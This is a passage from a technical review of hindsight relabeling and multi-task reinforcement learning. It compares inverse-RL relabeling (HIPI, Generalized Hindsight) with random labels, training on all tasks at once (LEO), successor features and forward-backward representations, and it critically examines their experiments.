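The bias may be useful. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Eysenbach and colleagues pointed out that an inverse RL algorithm with perfect information might never assign a poor trajectory to a hard task, because the trajectory would be so far from optimal. The agent would then get no relabeled data for that task until it had learned the task some other way. With the biased estimate, the least bad attempts so far become the examples, and the agent can improve from there. Generalized Hindsight deliberately uses much the same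 standard.

The same reviewer found the gap between the theory and the practical algorithm "a little jarring". That seems right, because the exact formula compares a trajectory with the best achievable behavior, while the algorithm compares a step with 31 others that happen to be in the same batch.

### HIPI-BC: copying relabeled trajectories

HIPI-BC uses the relabeled data for behavior cloning. It keeps whole trajectories in the buffer, so it can compute their returns exactly on every candidate task and has no need for Q̃. It estimates log Z(ψ) from the returns in the batch, draws a task ψ̃ for each trajectory and trains the policy to maximize

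Σ log π(a | s, ψ̃)

over the recorded states and actions. In the preprint, Eysenbach and colleagues explain why this should work. Relabeling brings the joint distribution of trajectories and tasks closer to the target, and cloning turns that distribution into a policy that can act.

On average, this amounts to copying each trajectory to task ψ with weight exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ)). Reward-weighted regression, an older method for single tasks, also gives more weight to actions that led to more reward. Z is constant when there is only one task, so it doesn't need to be computed. With several tasks, leaving Z out sends almost every trajectory to the task with the largest rewards, as in the table.

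### What the two lemmas prove

Eysenbach and colleagues prove two lemmas about the benefit of relabeling. Lemma 1 is that the relabeled data are at least as close to the target as the original data:

D(relabeled data ‖ p) ≤ D(original data ‖ p)

Relabeling with the posterior can't be worse than keeping all the commanded tasks, because keeping them is one possible relabeling distribution and the posterior is the best one.

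Lemma 2 shows that relabeling reduces the KL divergence by at least the average divergence between the original labels and the inferred ones. Early in training, an agent that acts at random produces trajectories that have little to do with its commanded tasks, so relabeling should help a lot. Once the agent behaves optimally, its commanded tasks already have the right distribution and relabeling changes nothing.

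One can get both lemmas by splitting the KL divergence into two parts:

D(q(τ, ψ) ‖ p(τ, ψ)) = D(q(τ) ‖ p(τ)) + average over τ of D(q(ψ | τ) ‖ p(ψ | τ))

The first part depends only on which trajectories are in the buffer, and the second only on their labels. Relabeling with the exact posterior makes the second part zero, so the improvement equals the lower bound in Lemma 2. The first part doesn't change, because even perfect labels don't improve the trajectories themselves.

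The lemmas compare labels for fixed trajectories. They don't prove that a policy trained on the relabeled data will get higher returns, and a small example shows that it may get lower ones. Suppose each episode consists of one action, and tasks A and B are equally common. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.4 on A and 0 on B, and action 2 gives 0.4 on B and 0 on A. The agent already takes the right action for its commanded task 90 percent of the time, so its average return is 0.36.

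The posterior assigns action 1 to task A with a probability of only 0.60, because a difference of 0.4 in return is weak evidence under the maximum-entropy model. Since the recorded actions are split evenly between actions 1 and 2, 60 percent of the data for A is action 1 after relabeling. A policy that clones these data takes the right action 60 percent of the time and earns an average return of 0.24, a third less than before.

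Lemma 1 still holds in this example. The KL divergence falls from 0.23 to zero, since the target is itself quite random when the rewards are small. If the rewards were ten times as large, the cloned policy would take the right action 98 percent of the time, up from the original 90 percent. So whether relabeling and cloning help here depends on the units of the reward.

### Why copying can lose ground

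*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) gives a more general reason for the loss. It analyzes methods that label behavior with an outcome it achieved and then clone it, and it cites HIPI as one of them. It shows that such a method in effect averages the agent's policies for all the tasks into one, then shifts that average toward actions that suit each task. The shift is an improvement, but the averaging can lose more than the shift recovers.

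In the example above, the agent had one policy that favored action 1 and another that favored action 2. Averaging them gives a policy that takes each action half the time, and the labels only bring the probability of the right action back up to 60 percent. The 2022 paper has a similar example with one state and two tasks, in which returns fall by about 13 percent. It also proves that repeating the procedure can make the policy worse with each repetition. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the drop in performance occurs even if the cloning is perfect.

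Averaging does no harm if different tasks take the agent to different states, and it may even help if they call for similar actions. It hurts when tasks share states but require different actions there. The authors' remedy is to divide the cloned policy by the average policy, which leaves only the shift, and to apply this shift to the old policy for the task:

new π(a | s, ψ) ∝ old π(a | s, ψ) × cloned π(a | s, ψ) / average π(a | s)

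For task A, this gives 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.08 for action 1 and 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.08 for action 2. The new policy takes the right action 93 percent of the time, up from 90. To guarantee near-optimal policies in longer episodes, Eysenbach and colleagues also have to discard a relabeled trajectory unless the policies for the old and new tasks would have produced it with nearly equal probability. They left this second change out of their main experiments.

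In practice the problem is often small. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the corrected method beat plain relabeling and cloning by a median of only 3 percent. The median gain was 149 percent when the researchers made the distribution of actions uneven, and 62 percent when they made the distribution of goals uneven. They suspect the usual benchmarks are accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform.

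Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exactly imitating a policy's successful trajectories can't lower its success rate. This seems to contradict the result above, but the two are compatible because they use different baselines. Russo compares the new policy with the single policy that produced the data. If the data come from many task-conditioned policies, that baseline is their average. In the example, the cloned policy succeeds more often than the average policy (60 percent against 50) but less often than the agent's own policy for the task (90 percent), which is the one a multi-task agent needs to beat.

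Russo's guarantee also concerns trajectories that either succeed or fail, and he distinguishes this from weighting trajectories by an exponential of their reward, as HIPI-BC generally does. Exponential weighting becomes a selection of successes only if the reward, like the infinite penalty above, gives every trajectory a weight of one or zero.

### Unequal amounts of data per task

Under Lemma 1, relabeling can also change how much data each task gets, whereas updating only the policy keeps every task at its prior probability. Suppose nine in ten trajectories in the buffer are like τ₁ in the table and the rest are like τ₂. With the table's values of log Z, ψ₁ receives about 80 percent of the relabeled data, although the agent has to perform each task half the time. The KL divergence penalizes this imbalance, but a better fit between trajectories and labels can outweigh the penalty.

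Estimating Z from the batch happens to reduce the effect. In a batch with the same nine-to-one mix, the many copies of τ₁ raise the estimate of Z(ψ₁) more than that of Z(ψ₂), so the share of ψ₁ falls to about 58 percent. But this doesn't guarantee that every task gets enough data, as the example with the tiny rewards shows.

The averaging problem doesn't apply to HIPI-RL in the same form, because HIPI-RL improves the policy with SAC instead of copying actions, and the labels only determine which steps SAC trains on for each task. The lemmas are still a poor guide to how much to relabel. Lemma 1 implies that relabeling everything should be best, but when Eysenbach and colleagues relabeled every step, learning was often worse than with no relabeling. They therefore relabeled half the steps and kept the commanded tasks for the rest, which they suspect supply useful failures. They also tried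 following the derivation literally, alternating between maximum-entropy RL and relabeling with cloning, but couldn't get this to outperform maximum-entropy RL alone.

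## Does relabeling with inferred tasks speed up learning?

In simulation, agents that relabel their trajectories with inferred tasks usually need fewer interactions with the environment to reach a given return, and many also end up with a higher return (Li et al., 2020; Eysenbach et al., 2020). It is less clear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right task, because randomly chosen tasks were also surprisingly good labels.

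### Generalized Hindsight and its baselines

Li and colleagues tested AIR and Advantage relabeling in five simulated environments. They trained each method ten times with different random seeds.

| Environment | What the task specifies | Compared with HER? |
|---|---|---|
| PointTrajectory | Direction, wavelength and amplitude of a wavy curve to follow | No |
| PointReacher | Goal, obstacle and three weights | Yes, for the goal |
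| Fetch, a robot arm with noisy controls | The same, in three dimensions | Yes, for the goal |
| HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner | Weights on speed, rotation, height and energy use | No |
| AntDirection, the four-legged robot | Running direction | No |

One baseline was SAC without relabeling, and another relabeled trajectories with randomly drawn tasks. AIR and Advantage relabeling learned faster and reached higher final returns than every baseline in all five environments. AIR sometimes needed only 20 percent as many interactions as the baselines. Depending on the weights it received, the trained runner stood still to save energy, ran in either direction or did a front flip.

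The 20 percent figure is a best case. The paper presents its results as learning curves and gives no average. The curves also show progress by number of interactions rather than computing time. That is the right measure for a physical robot, which can wear out or break. In a simulator, however, interactions run quickly, and AIR's many comparisons add significant computing time.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues noted that some error bars overlap, suggested that ten runs may be too few, and pointed out that all the environments were non-standard. Another reviewer thought the tasks were very similar to goal-reaching tasks, since most vary a target position or a running direction. The runner is the clearest exception because its tasks are sets of weights, and relabeling helped there too.

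Rewards in these environments are also rarer than the formulas suggest. In AntDirection, any heading earns a reward on only one task in twelve. In PointTrajectory, straying 0.1 from the curve cuts the reward by 86 percent, and the point can move that far in one step. An agent that rarely gets a reward on its commanded task can gain a lot from relabeling. Li and colleagues conclude that relabeling helps even where rewards are plentiful, but only the results for the runner are good evidence for this.

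In AntDirection, the networks receive one number for the task and 111 for the state, so the task can easily have too little effect on their output. To give the baselines a fair chance, Li and colleagues repeated the task number five times in the input and fed it into every layer of the networks. They report that such changes were crucial for getting the baselines to work at all, while Generalized Hindsight benefited less.

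To check whether the labels make sense, they also trained a PointReacher policy until it stopped improving, had it attempt 1,000 random tasks, and applied each relabeling rule to the resulting trajectories, with 100 candidate tasks to choose from. AIR's labels had roughly the same energy weight as the commanded tasks, even though AIR had only ten stored trajectories for comparison. The highest-return rule did poorly. But this is an easy test for inverse RL, because a trained agent's trajectories are good attempts at the commanded tasks. Relabeling matters most early in training, when many trajectories aren't good attempts at any task.

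### HIPI-RL on goal-reaching tasks

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested HIPI-RL on the gridworld with two crossing paths, one from A to B and one from C to D. When they ran Q-learning with HER's labels, the agent reached only the six goals along the top row. With labels from inverse RL, it reached all ten.

The example fairly illustrates what HER misses, but it doesn't show that fixing the problem requires inverse RL. With ten goals, random relabeling would assign goal D to the steps leaving A about a tenth of the time, which would probably be enough for Q-learning to join the two paths.

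The main experiments used six simulated domains: a four-legged robot that walks to a goal, a robotic finger that turns a knob, a two-dimensional arm, a point that navigates around obstacles, and models of two real robot arms, Sawyer and Jaco, that reach for a target. Eysenbach and colleagues compared HIPI-RL with final-state relabeling, relabeling with a later state from the same trajectory, relabeling with random tasks, and SAC without relabeling. HIPI-RL learned at least as quickly as every alternative in all six domains and often reached a higher return. Unlike HIPI-RL, HER also requires the user to specify which parts of the state make up the goal. For the four-legged robot, these are the two coordinates of its center of mass.

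HER did well in some domains but worse than random relabeling in others. This is surprising, since Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that goals from the same episode beat random ones. Part of the reason may be how Eysenbach and colleagues implemented HER. According to their preprint, they added one copy of each step, relabeled with a goal taken from the next four states. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results with four or eight substitute goals per step, taken from anywhere later in the episode. Episodes in some of the domains can last 1,000 steps, and a goal at most four steps away gives the agent little practice at reaching distant ones. HIPI-RL may therefore have beaten a rather weak form of HER.

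Eysenbach and colleagues then made two of the domains much harder by shrinking the targets. The preprint gives radii of 0.01 and 0.003 for the two-dimensional arm, and of 0.1 and 0.01 for the Jaco arm. Only HIPI-RL made any progress with the very small targets.

Random relabeling would stop working here because the hand would rarely be at a randomly chosen goal. The Jaco arm's goals come from a box with a volume of about 0.015. A target with a radius of 0.1 fills 28 percent of that volume, so a hand in the middle of the box is within range of 28 percent of all possible goals. With a radius of 0.01, it is within range of only about one goal in 3,600.

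HER's failure is harder to understand, because its substitute goal is always one that the trajectory reached, however small the target. HIPI-RL's success is also puzzling. It chooses among the 32 goals in its batch, and even when the hand is in the middle of the box, one of those goals would be within 0.01 of the hand less than one percent of the time. Its labels must have helped in some other way, perhaps by matching steps with goals that the agent was likely to reach soon afterward.

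### How good are random labels?

Eysenbach and colleagues found that the number of gradient steps (network updates) per environment step affected results most. They tried 1, 3, 10 and 30 for every method and plotted the best result. In the preprint, they call random relabeling with more gradient steps "a remarkably competitive baseline".

The four-legged robot shows why this might be. Its goals lie on a circle with a radius of 1, and it succeeds if it gets within 0.3 of the goal. Once it has reached any point on the circle, about one random goal in ten is close enough to count as a success, so random labels produce a fair number of successes along with many failures. Each additional gradient step draws new labels for recorded steps, so the agent learns more from the same experience.

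The comparison with random labels also measures what inference contributes, because random relabeling shares data between tasks but doesn't infer which tasks to assign. SAC without relabeling does neither, so comparing it with HIPI-RL doesn't separate the two effects. HIPI-RL stayed ahead of random relabeling, but Eysenbach and colleagues give the results only as curves, so the lead is hard to quantify across domains. The curves also don't show differences in computation. If one method does best with 30 gradient steps and another with 1, the first performs 30 times as many updates for the same number of interactions.

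Li and colleagues list a single number of gradient steps for each environment. If random relabeling needs more updates than the other methods, this may be why it looks weaker in their experiments. They later tried a stronger version in PointTrajectory that gave new random tasks to 80 percent of every batch. The agent learned faster during the first quarter of training than with random labels drawn only once, but it ended at about the same level, below Advantage relabeling. They explain that a random label will sometimes match a trajectory with a task it suits, which is useful while the agent is bad at everything. As the agent improves, such a match rarely shows it anything better than what it already does.

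This seems plausible, and it would mean that inference matters more later in training. However, PointTrajectory is one small environment, and a narrow curve is hard to hit by chance.

### Beyond goals

HER and random relabeling both work for goals, so the case for inverse RL depends more on general reward functions. Eysenbach and colleagues tested three families:

- The two-dimensional arm had to reach one of 32 fixed targets.
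- A two-legged walker received a weighted sum of rewards for torso height, forward speed and the positions of its feet, minus a cost for effort.
- The Sawyer arm had to come within a given distance of a goal, and the task specified both the goal and the distance.

HIPI-RL learned faster than random relabeling and no relabeling in all three families. Its final return was clearly higher in two of them.

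Eysenbach and colleagues left HER out because they consider it inapplicable to these families. That is true of the walker, whose weights don't correspond to any state, but the other two families still involve reaching goals. One could relabel the Sawyer arm's goal and leave the distance unchanged, as Li and colleagues did with HER on PointReacher. For the 32 targets, one could relabel with whichever target the arm happened to touch. So the walker is the only one of the three where HER can't be used at all. Counting the runner of Li and colleagues, there are two environments whose tasks consist only of weights, and inferred tasks beat random ones in both.

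### Generalized Hindsight against HIPI-RL

The submitted version of the paper by Li and colleagues compared Generalized Hindsight with HIPI-RL on only one task, so two reviewers asked for HIPI-RL as a baseline in every experiment. The final version extends the comparison to the main experiments, which also include a humanoid robot that the preprint did not cover. Generalized Hindsight needed fewer interactions than HIPI-RL. HIPI-RL also took about four times as long to train in simple environments and up to 11 times as long in complex ones, where training could last two weeks. Much of the extra time comes from relabeling the same steps repeatedly.

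Li and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in HIPI-RL, because its Q-function can hardly give a step a high value on a task until the agent has seen good data for that task. Generalized Hindsight depends less on what the networks have learned because it computes returns directly from the reward function.

The explanation makes sense, but the group that developed the winning method ran the comparison in environments it had designed. HIPI-RL's results depend heavily on the number of gradient steps, so settings that suit Generalized Hindsight could easily make HIPI-RL look worse than it is. An independent comparison with separate tuning for each method would be more convincing.

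### Why relabel only half the data?

HIPI-RL relabels only half of the steps it draws from the buffer, because relabeling all of them often worked worse than relabeling none. Eysenbach and colleagues took the 50 percent figure from earlier work, so it may not be the best proportion. Generalized Hindsight also uses 50 percent.

They speculate that the commanded tasks act as "hard-negative mining", which means training on failures that are easy to mistake for successes. Suppose the Sawyer arm is commanded to touch a target and stops just short of it. Under that task, the agent can learn from the near miss that almost touching the target earns no reward. If relabeling always assigned such trajectories a goal that suits them better, the Q-function could keep overestimating the value of near misses.

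Alternating between maximum-entropy RL and relabeling with cloning also failed to beat maximum-entropy RL alone. Eysenbach and colleagues still expect it to work with the right inverse RL algorithm, but they give no evidence for this. The version that worked uses inferred labels to supplement ordinary off-policy learning. This is a smaller role than in the derivation, where relabeling and RL are equal ways to improve the same objective.

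### Cloning demonstrations without labels

The HIPI-BC experiments instead test whether inverse RL can recover the tasks of competent demonstrators. Eysenbach and colleagues trained policies with off-policy RL and recorded 1,000 demonstrations in each of two domains. In one, a two-legged runner had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 meters per second. In the other, a four-legged robot had a linear reward function. For a third domain, they combined 100 demonstrations for each of nine tasks at a simulated desk, such as pushing a button or moving a block. They then discarded all the task labels, inferred new ones with inverse RL, and trained a policy on the relabeled data with behavior cloning.

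HIPI-BC earned much higher returns in all three domains than a policy that cloned the same demonstrations without task labels. But that baseline is easy to beat, because a policy with no input specifying which of nine tasks to perform can't do well on all of them, and Eysenbach and colleagues report that it did no better than acting at random. A comparison with cloning that uses the discarded labels would be more useful, since it would show how much performance is lost by inferring the labels with inverse RL.

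The tasks were also easy to tell apart. A target speed is easy to infer from a demonstration that matches it. In the desk environment, according to the preprint, Eysenbach and colleagues chose the nine of 19 tasks that demonstrations of other tasks were least likely to solve by accident. They wanted the most challenging tasks, but this choice makes inverse RL easier, because a demonstration that earns a high return on one of these tasks was almost certainly meant for it.

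They also used the runner to test the partition function. They added a constant to the reward for one target speed and compared HIPI-BC with a version that doesn't subtract log Z. The larger the constant, the worse that version performed, because it assigned too many demonstrations to the favored speed. HIPI-BC's performance didn't change, as the algebra guarantees. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that leaving out log Z does real harm to the policy.

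### Later comparisons

No direct replications of either 2020 paper seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Peng and Gangwani, 2021) is the closest test by another group. It compares HIPI, random relabeling and no relabeling, all with the same learning algorithm. The setting is meta-RL, where the agent isn't told its task. The agent makes a few exploratory attempts, infers the task from the rewards, and then adapts to it.

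In five environments with sparse rewards, HIPI and random relabeling both did far better than no relabeling. In two environments where a robot had to run at a given speed and received a graded reward at every step, relabeling of any kind made little difference. Wan and colleagues think the agent can immediately infer its task from such a reward, so it has less need for data from other tasks. Their own relabeling method did help in a third environment with graded rewards, where the reward combined 18 features of the robot's state.

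These results fit quite well with those from 2020. Relabeling helps when rewards are rare, and it can also help when rewards are frequent but combine many terms, as they do for the runner and the walker. It may do little for a simple graded reward, because the agent can already learn from that reward how to improve.

Wan and colleagues also argue that return is the wrong basis for choosing labels in meta-RL. In their example, each of four tasks has a goal in one corner of a square and a penalty zone in the same quadrant. A trajectory that hovers in one penalty zone has a return of −58 on that zone's task and −20 on each of the other three. HIPI would almost never assign the trajectory to that zone's task, although the penalties reveal that task to the agent. Their method, Hindsight Foresight Relabeling (HFR), instead estimates how well the agent would do on a task after adapting to the trajectory.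 HFR beat both HIPI and random relabeling in the sparse environments.

Some tests of HFR also bear on the 2020 methods. Removing the partition function hurt performance, as it did for HIPI-BC. Sampling the label in proportion to its probability worked better than always taking the most probable task, which supports HIPI's rule over the fixed choice in Generalized Hindsight. HFR also performed well with a reward function it had learned from data. This matters because the 2020 experiments all relied on hand-written reward functions, which are harder to get outside a simulator.

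Two papers from 2026 compare relabeling strategies without testing either of the 2020 methods. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) is about agents that learn a range of skills without external reward. It compares labeling data with the commanded skill, a random skill or a skill inferred from the agent's movement, using a simulated four-legged robot and four seeds. The final method keeps the commanded skill if it is rare among the inferred ones and otherwise relabels, so that rarer skills don't lose their data to common ones.

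In a simple version of Craftax, Matthews and colleagues compared no relabeling, relabeling with random goals, relabeling with goals the agent had achieved, and combinations of the two, training for 500 million steps with each. Using one random goal and one achieved goal for each stretch of behavior worked best. Both kinds of label evidently help, even though the random goals are chosen without looking at the trajectory.

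## Why not train every task on every trajectory?

Random labels and carefully chosen ones both help, which suggests that most trajectories contain something useful for many tasks. An agent could therefore train every task on every trajectory instead of choosing labels. Training for each task would then include all the trajectories useful to it, even those a relabeling rule would have assigned only to other tasks.

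Training every task on every trajectory takes a lot of computation with a task-conditioned network, which handles one task at a time. Training on 500 tasks takes about 500 times as many passes through the network as training on one. (HIPI-RL already does part of this computation, since it computes Q-values for 32 tasks on every step to choose one.) If the family of tasks is small, a single network can output values for all of them at once. If it is continuous, the agent needs a formula that covers infinitely many rewards, and such formulas restrict the form of the rewards.

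### One output per task

Learning many tasks from one stream of experience predates the two methods from 2020. *The Intentional Unintentional Agent* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated fist that pushes colored blocks around a tabletop. Each task is a relation between two objects, such as "near" or "north of", and its reward is 1 when the relation holds and 0 otherwise. A fist and two blocks form three pairs, and six relations for each pair make 18 tasks. The replay buffer stores all 18 rewards for every step.

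The policy and value networks have some layers that all tasks share, followed by a separate branch, or head, for each task. On every recorded step, each head i moves its estimate Qⁱ(s, a) toward

rⁱ + γ Qⁱ(s′, πⁱ(s′))

where rⁱ is the step's reward on task i and πⁱ(s′) is the action that the policy for task i would take next. Only one policy, the "intentional" one, controls the fist during training. The others learn off-policy from whatever it does.

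The agent learned faster to bring the two blocks together when it trained on six tasks than on one, and fastest when it trained on all 18. In a harder task, it had to gather three blocks on a pad in the corner. DDPG never succeeded when it trained on that task alone, but the agent did when it learned 7 or 43 tasks at once.

This speedup has a different cause from the speedup in hindsight relabeling. The intentional task gets a reward for every recorded step even without the other heads, so the extra tasks don't give it more labeled data. They must help through the shared layers, which also affect how the fist moves. The 17 other policies improved too, although none of them ever controlled the fist, and this is better evidence for sharing data.

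The agent also needs a rule for choosing which task to pursue. Cabi and colleagues tried acting with a random mixture of policies and switching policies after each success, but pursuing one of the hardest tasks worked best. Easy tasks filled the buffer with easy experience. They caution that their tasks were nested, since the fist has to approach a block before it can bring two together. An attempt at the hardest task therefore passes through many of the easier ones, which wouldn't be true of tasks like running north and running south.

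### Hundreds of goals in one pass

Matthews and colleagues extended this approach to 512 goals in Craftax. Their method, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), uses a network that receives the state but not the goal and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. The agent chooses actions using the values for the commanded goal. LEO uses each recorded step to make one Q-learning update for every goal.

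LEO ran only 34 percent slower than training on a single goal. Relabeling each step with all 512 goals in an ordinary goal-conditioned network was 264 times slower than LEO, so Matthews and colleagues didn't run that version to completion.

Suppose the agent picks up its first piece of coal by accident. If it draws one random goal for that step, the chance of drawing "have one piece of coal" is 1 in 512. HER has better odds because it draws only from goals that the agent achieved. But in Craftax the agent achieves many goals at every step, so HER can still miss the coal goal, while LEO always includes it.

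LEO requires only a reward function for each goal, so it doesn't need HER's binary rewards or its map from each state to a single goal. Graded rewards would work in principle, although Matthews and colleagues tested only rewards for success or failure. They found that LEO's value estimates often diverged in Craftax unless kept between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns there. Many general reward families have no such convenient range.

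Whether LEO does better than selective relabeling depends on the number of goals. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, LEO did worse than the combination of HER and PQN, the Q-learning algorithm on which LEO builds. In the full game, which has 512 goals, HER improved PQN only slightly, and LEO did much better than PQN with or without HER. However, Matthews and colleagues chose their HER settings in the simpler game, so tuning them for the full game might have closed some of the gap.

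LEO also did worse than the ordinary networks on many easy goals. An ordinary network can devote all of its computation to the commanded goal, while LEO's network has to produce good answers for 512 goals at once. Dual LEO fixes this by training both kinds of network on the same experience. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of their value estimates, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's. LEO learned to collect coal early in training, but not very well. Its occasional successes gave the ordinary network examples to learn from, and the ordinary network then became much better at it. An ordinary network trained alone never learned this goal. Another version, which trains an ordinary policy to imitate LEO's preferred actions, had the highest success rate in both games.

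A network can't have a separate output for every task in a continuous family. For a four-legged robot in a maze, Matthews and colleagues placed a grid of goals on the floor and used the nearest grid point as the goal. LEO beat every baseline in the smaller maze but did about as well as HER in the larger one. A grid works for two coordinates, but one with ten values for each of the six numbers in a PointReacher task would need a million outputs.

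### Successor features

Some continuous families allow a shortcut. The tasks of Li and colleagues' two-legged runner are weights on a few measured quantities, or features, such as speed and energy use. If φ(s, a) is the list of features for a step and ψ is the list of weights, the reward is

r_ψ(s, a) = ψ · φ(s, a)

where the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding the results. The expected return of a policy π is then

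Q^π(s, a, ψ) = ψ · Φ^π(s, a)

where Φ^π(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of the features when the agent takes action a and then follows π. These sums are the policy's successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used to transfer learning between tasks with different rewards. The weights don't appear in Φ^π, so an agent that has learned it can evaluate the policy under every possible weighting without further training.

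Here is an example with two policies and two tasks. The weights are on speed and on energy, and energy use counts as negative.

| Policy | Total speed | Total energy | Return with weights 0.8, 0.6 | Return with weights 0.6, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run | 50 | −20 | 28 | 14 |
| Slow walk | 30 | −2 | 22.8 | 16.4 |

The fast run is better on one task and the slow walk on the other. But successor features only evaluate policies the agent already has. The best policy for the second task might be a brisk walk that isn't in the table, and the agent would have to learn it separately.

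Matthews and colleagues note that goals are the special case of this scheme in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. PointReacher fits only partly, because its reward is linear in the three weights but moving the goal or the obstacle changes the features.

### Forward-backward representations

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removes both restrictions in theory. Its method learns the features as well as the policies, and it covers any reward function. It relies on the successor measure M^π(s, a, X), the expected discounted time the agent will spend in a set of states X after taking action a in state s and then following π. Multiplying the time in each state by that state's reward and summing over all states gives the policy's expected return for any reward function.

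A full table of such times would be far too large, so the method approximates it with two neural networks. The forward network F takes the current state, the action and a vector z. The backward network B takes a possible future state s′. For a policy π_z that receives z as its task input, training aims at

M^{π_z}(s, a, ds′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(ds′)

where ρ is the distribution of states in the training data and ds′ stands for a small region around s′. Multiplying by a reward r(s′) and summing over states gives the return of π_z on that reward:

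Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = average over ρ of r(s′) B(s′)

The reward function therefore enters only through the vector z_r. The method also trains each policy π_z to choose the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. When z = z_r, this product is the policy's own expected return on r. The policy then always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, which is the condition for being optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that this policy is optimal for r when the approximation is exact.

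In a gridworld with 100 cells, z could be the list of 100 rewards, and F would list the expected discounted visits to each cell. Realistic problems have far more states than z has components, so rewards that differ only in ways B doesn't capture get the same z and the same policy.

Training uses no rewards. It pairs randomly drawn vectors z with recorded steps, regardless of why the agent took those steps. This resembles random relabeling, except that each update also trains the networks to predict how often the policy will visit many other states.

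### Inferring a task from a demonstration

The same networks can turn a demonstration into a task. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, start from a reward that is high wherever the demonstrator spent more time than the training data did. In symbols, r(s) = ρ_e(s) / ρ(s), where ρ_e is the distribution of states in the demonstration. When one puts this into the formula for z_r, ρ cancels and leaves

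z = (1/n) × [B(s₁) + B(s₂) + … + B(s_n)]

for the n states that the demonstrator visited. The agent averages B over those states and uses the result as its task. It needs neither the demonstrator's actions nor a search over candidate tasks.

This rule treats every visited state as worth visiting, whereas HIPI infers which task the behavior was near-optimal for. In the PointReacher detour, the point spends two of its 20 steps on the bend and 18 at the goal. With evenly spread training data, the inferred reward would be large at the goal and small on the bend. An agent starting from the same place would take the detour, since it adds no steps and collects a little more reward. But the inferred reward doesn't include the obstacle, so an agent starting elsewhere would have no reason to avoid it.

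Another of their rules, closer to inverse RL, searches for the z whose policy gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. When the dynamics are deterministic, HIPI's score R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ) is the log probability of the recorded actions under the ideal policy for ψ. Their rule uses a pretrained policy instead of the ideal one, so it doesn't have to estimate a partition function.

Pirotta and colleagues tested these rules on 21 tasks with four simulated bodies. They pretrained on data from unsupervised exploration and then gave each method one demonstration by an expert RL agent. The score is the imitator's return as a percentage of the expert's.

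| Method | Average score | Time per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning from scratch | 30.9 | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| RL that rewards the agent for matching the demonstration | 70.0 | 7 hours 3 minutes |
| Average of B | 68.8 | Under 5 seconds |
| Most probable actions | 68.2 | 1 minute |

Averaging B thus did almost as well as the best method that trains from scratch for each demonstration, though the times exclude pretraining. Goal-reaching policies did slightly better when their goal was continually updated to the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration. The forward-backward version scored 76.6, and one trained with HER scored 72.3. However, this method can only retrace one recorded trajectory and doesn't produce a policy that works elsewhere.

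The demonstrators were also experts, so the scores don't show how well an average of B would describe a failed attempt.

### A humanoid with inferred labels

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. With so many possible movements, random exploration rarely produces anything useful, so the method adds about 29 hours of human motion capture, which records body positions but no actions or tasks. It labels each recording with its average B and trains the policy for that z to visit the same states. This is close to hindsight relabeling with an inferred task, except that the behavior comes from people and the labels change as B improves.

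They tested the trained model on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and a set of motions to follow, without further training. On average, it reached 73.4 percent of the performance of the best algorithms trained separately for each task. It earned 61 percent of those algorithms' return on the reward functions and followed 83 percent of motions it had not seen in training. Increasing the model from 25 million to 288 million parameters raised its share of the return on the reward functions to 72 percent.

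Return may understate how good the model's behavior was. When 50 people compared videos, they judged that the model and the specialist solved the reward tasks about equally often, and found the model more human-like in 83 percent of cases. The specialist exploited whatever the reward left unspecified, while the motion data kept the model close to ordinary human movement. The model did poorly on movements unlike those in the data, such as moving along the ground.

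*BFM-Zero* (2025) has since used one policy of this kind to follow motions, reach goals and optimize rewards on a real humanoid robot. But Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, improved the policies of four such methods by 10 to 40 percent with brief further training, so the original policies were some way from optimal. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) also finds that the usual way of inferring a task is brittle when the dynamics change, much as relabeling is.

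### When is choosing still worthwhile?

When there are only a few hundred tasks and their rewards take little compute to evaluate, training every task on every trajectory looks like the better default, preferably with a second network that specializes in the commanded task. The evidence is incomplete, because Matthews and colleagues compared LEO with HER but not with inverse RL.

Even then, an agent may not need to train on every task at every step. When Matthews and colleagues updated only a random subset of goals each time, LEO's success rate fell smoothly as the subset shrank. Dual LEO did about as well with 60 percent of the goals as with all of them, which would be useful if checking each goal took a lot of time or compute.

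With a large continuous family of tasks, each method has a limitation. Successor features need rewards that are linear in known features, and forward-backward representations lose any part of the reward that the task vector z can't express. Generalized Hindsight and HIPI work with any reward function that can be computed, but they may relabel a trajectory with the wrong task.

Choosing tasks still helps when computation is faster, because it concentrates a network's limited capacity on data that are informative for each task. Tirinzoni and colleagues also choose tasks. They could in theory draw z uniformly during training, but they draw many of their vectors from human motions and from states the agent has reached, so that the model uses more of its capacity on meaningful tasks. Sharing trajectories between tasks can also make a policy worse when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and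 can't try out its new behavior.

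## Is the task a trajectory scores best on the task it helps most?

Generalized Hindsight and HIPI both assign a trajectory to a task on which it does well. But performing a task well and helping an agent learn it are different things. One could measure the help as a difference in return:

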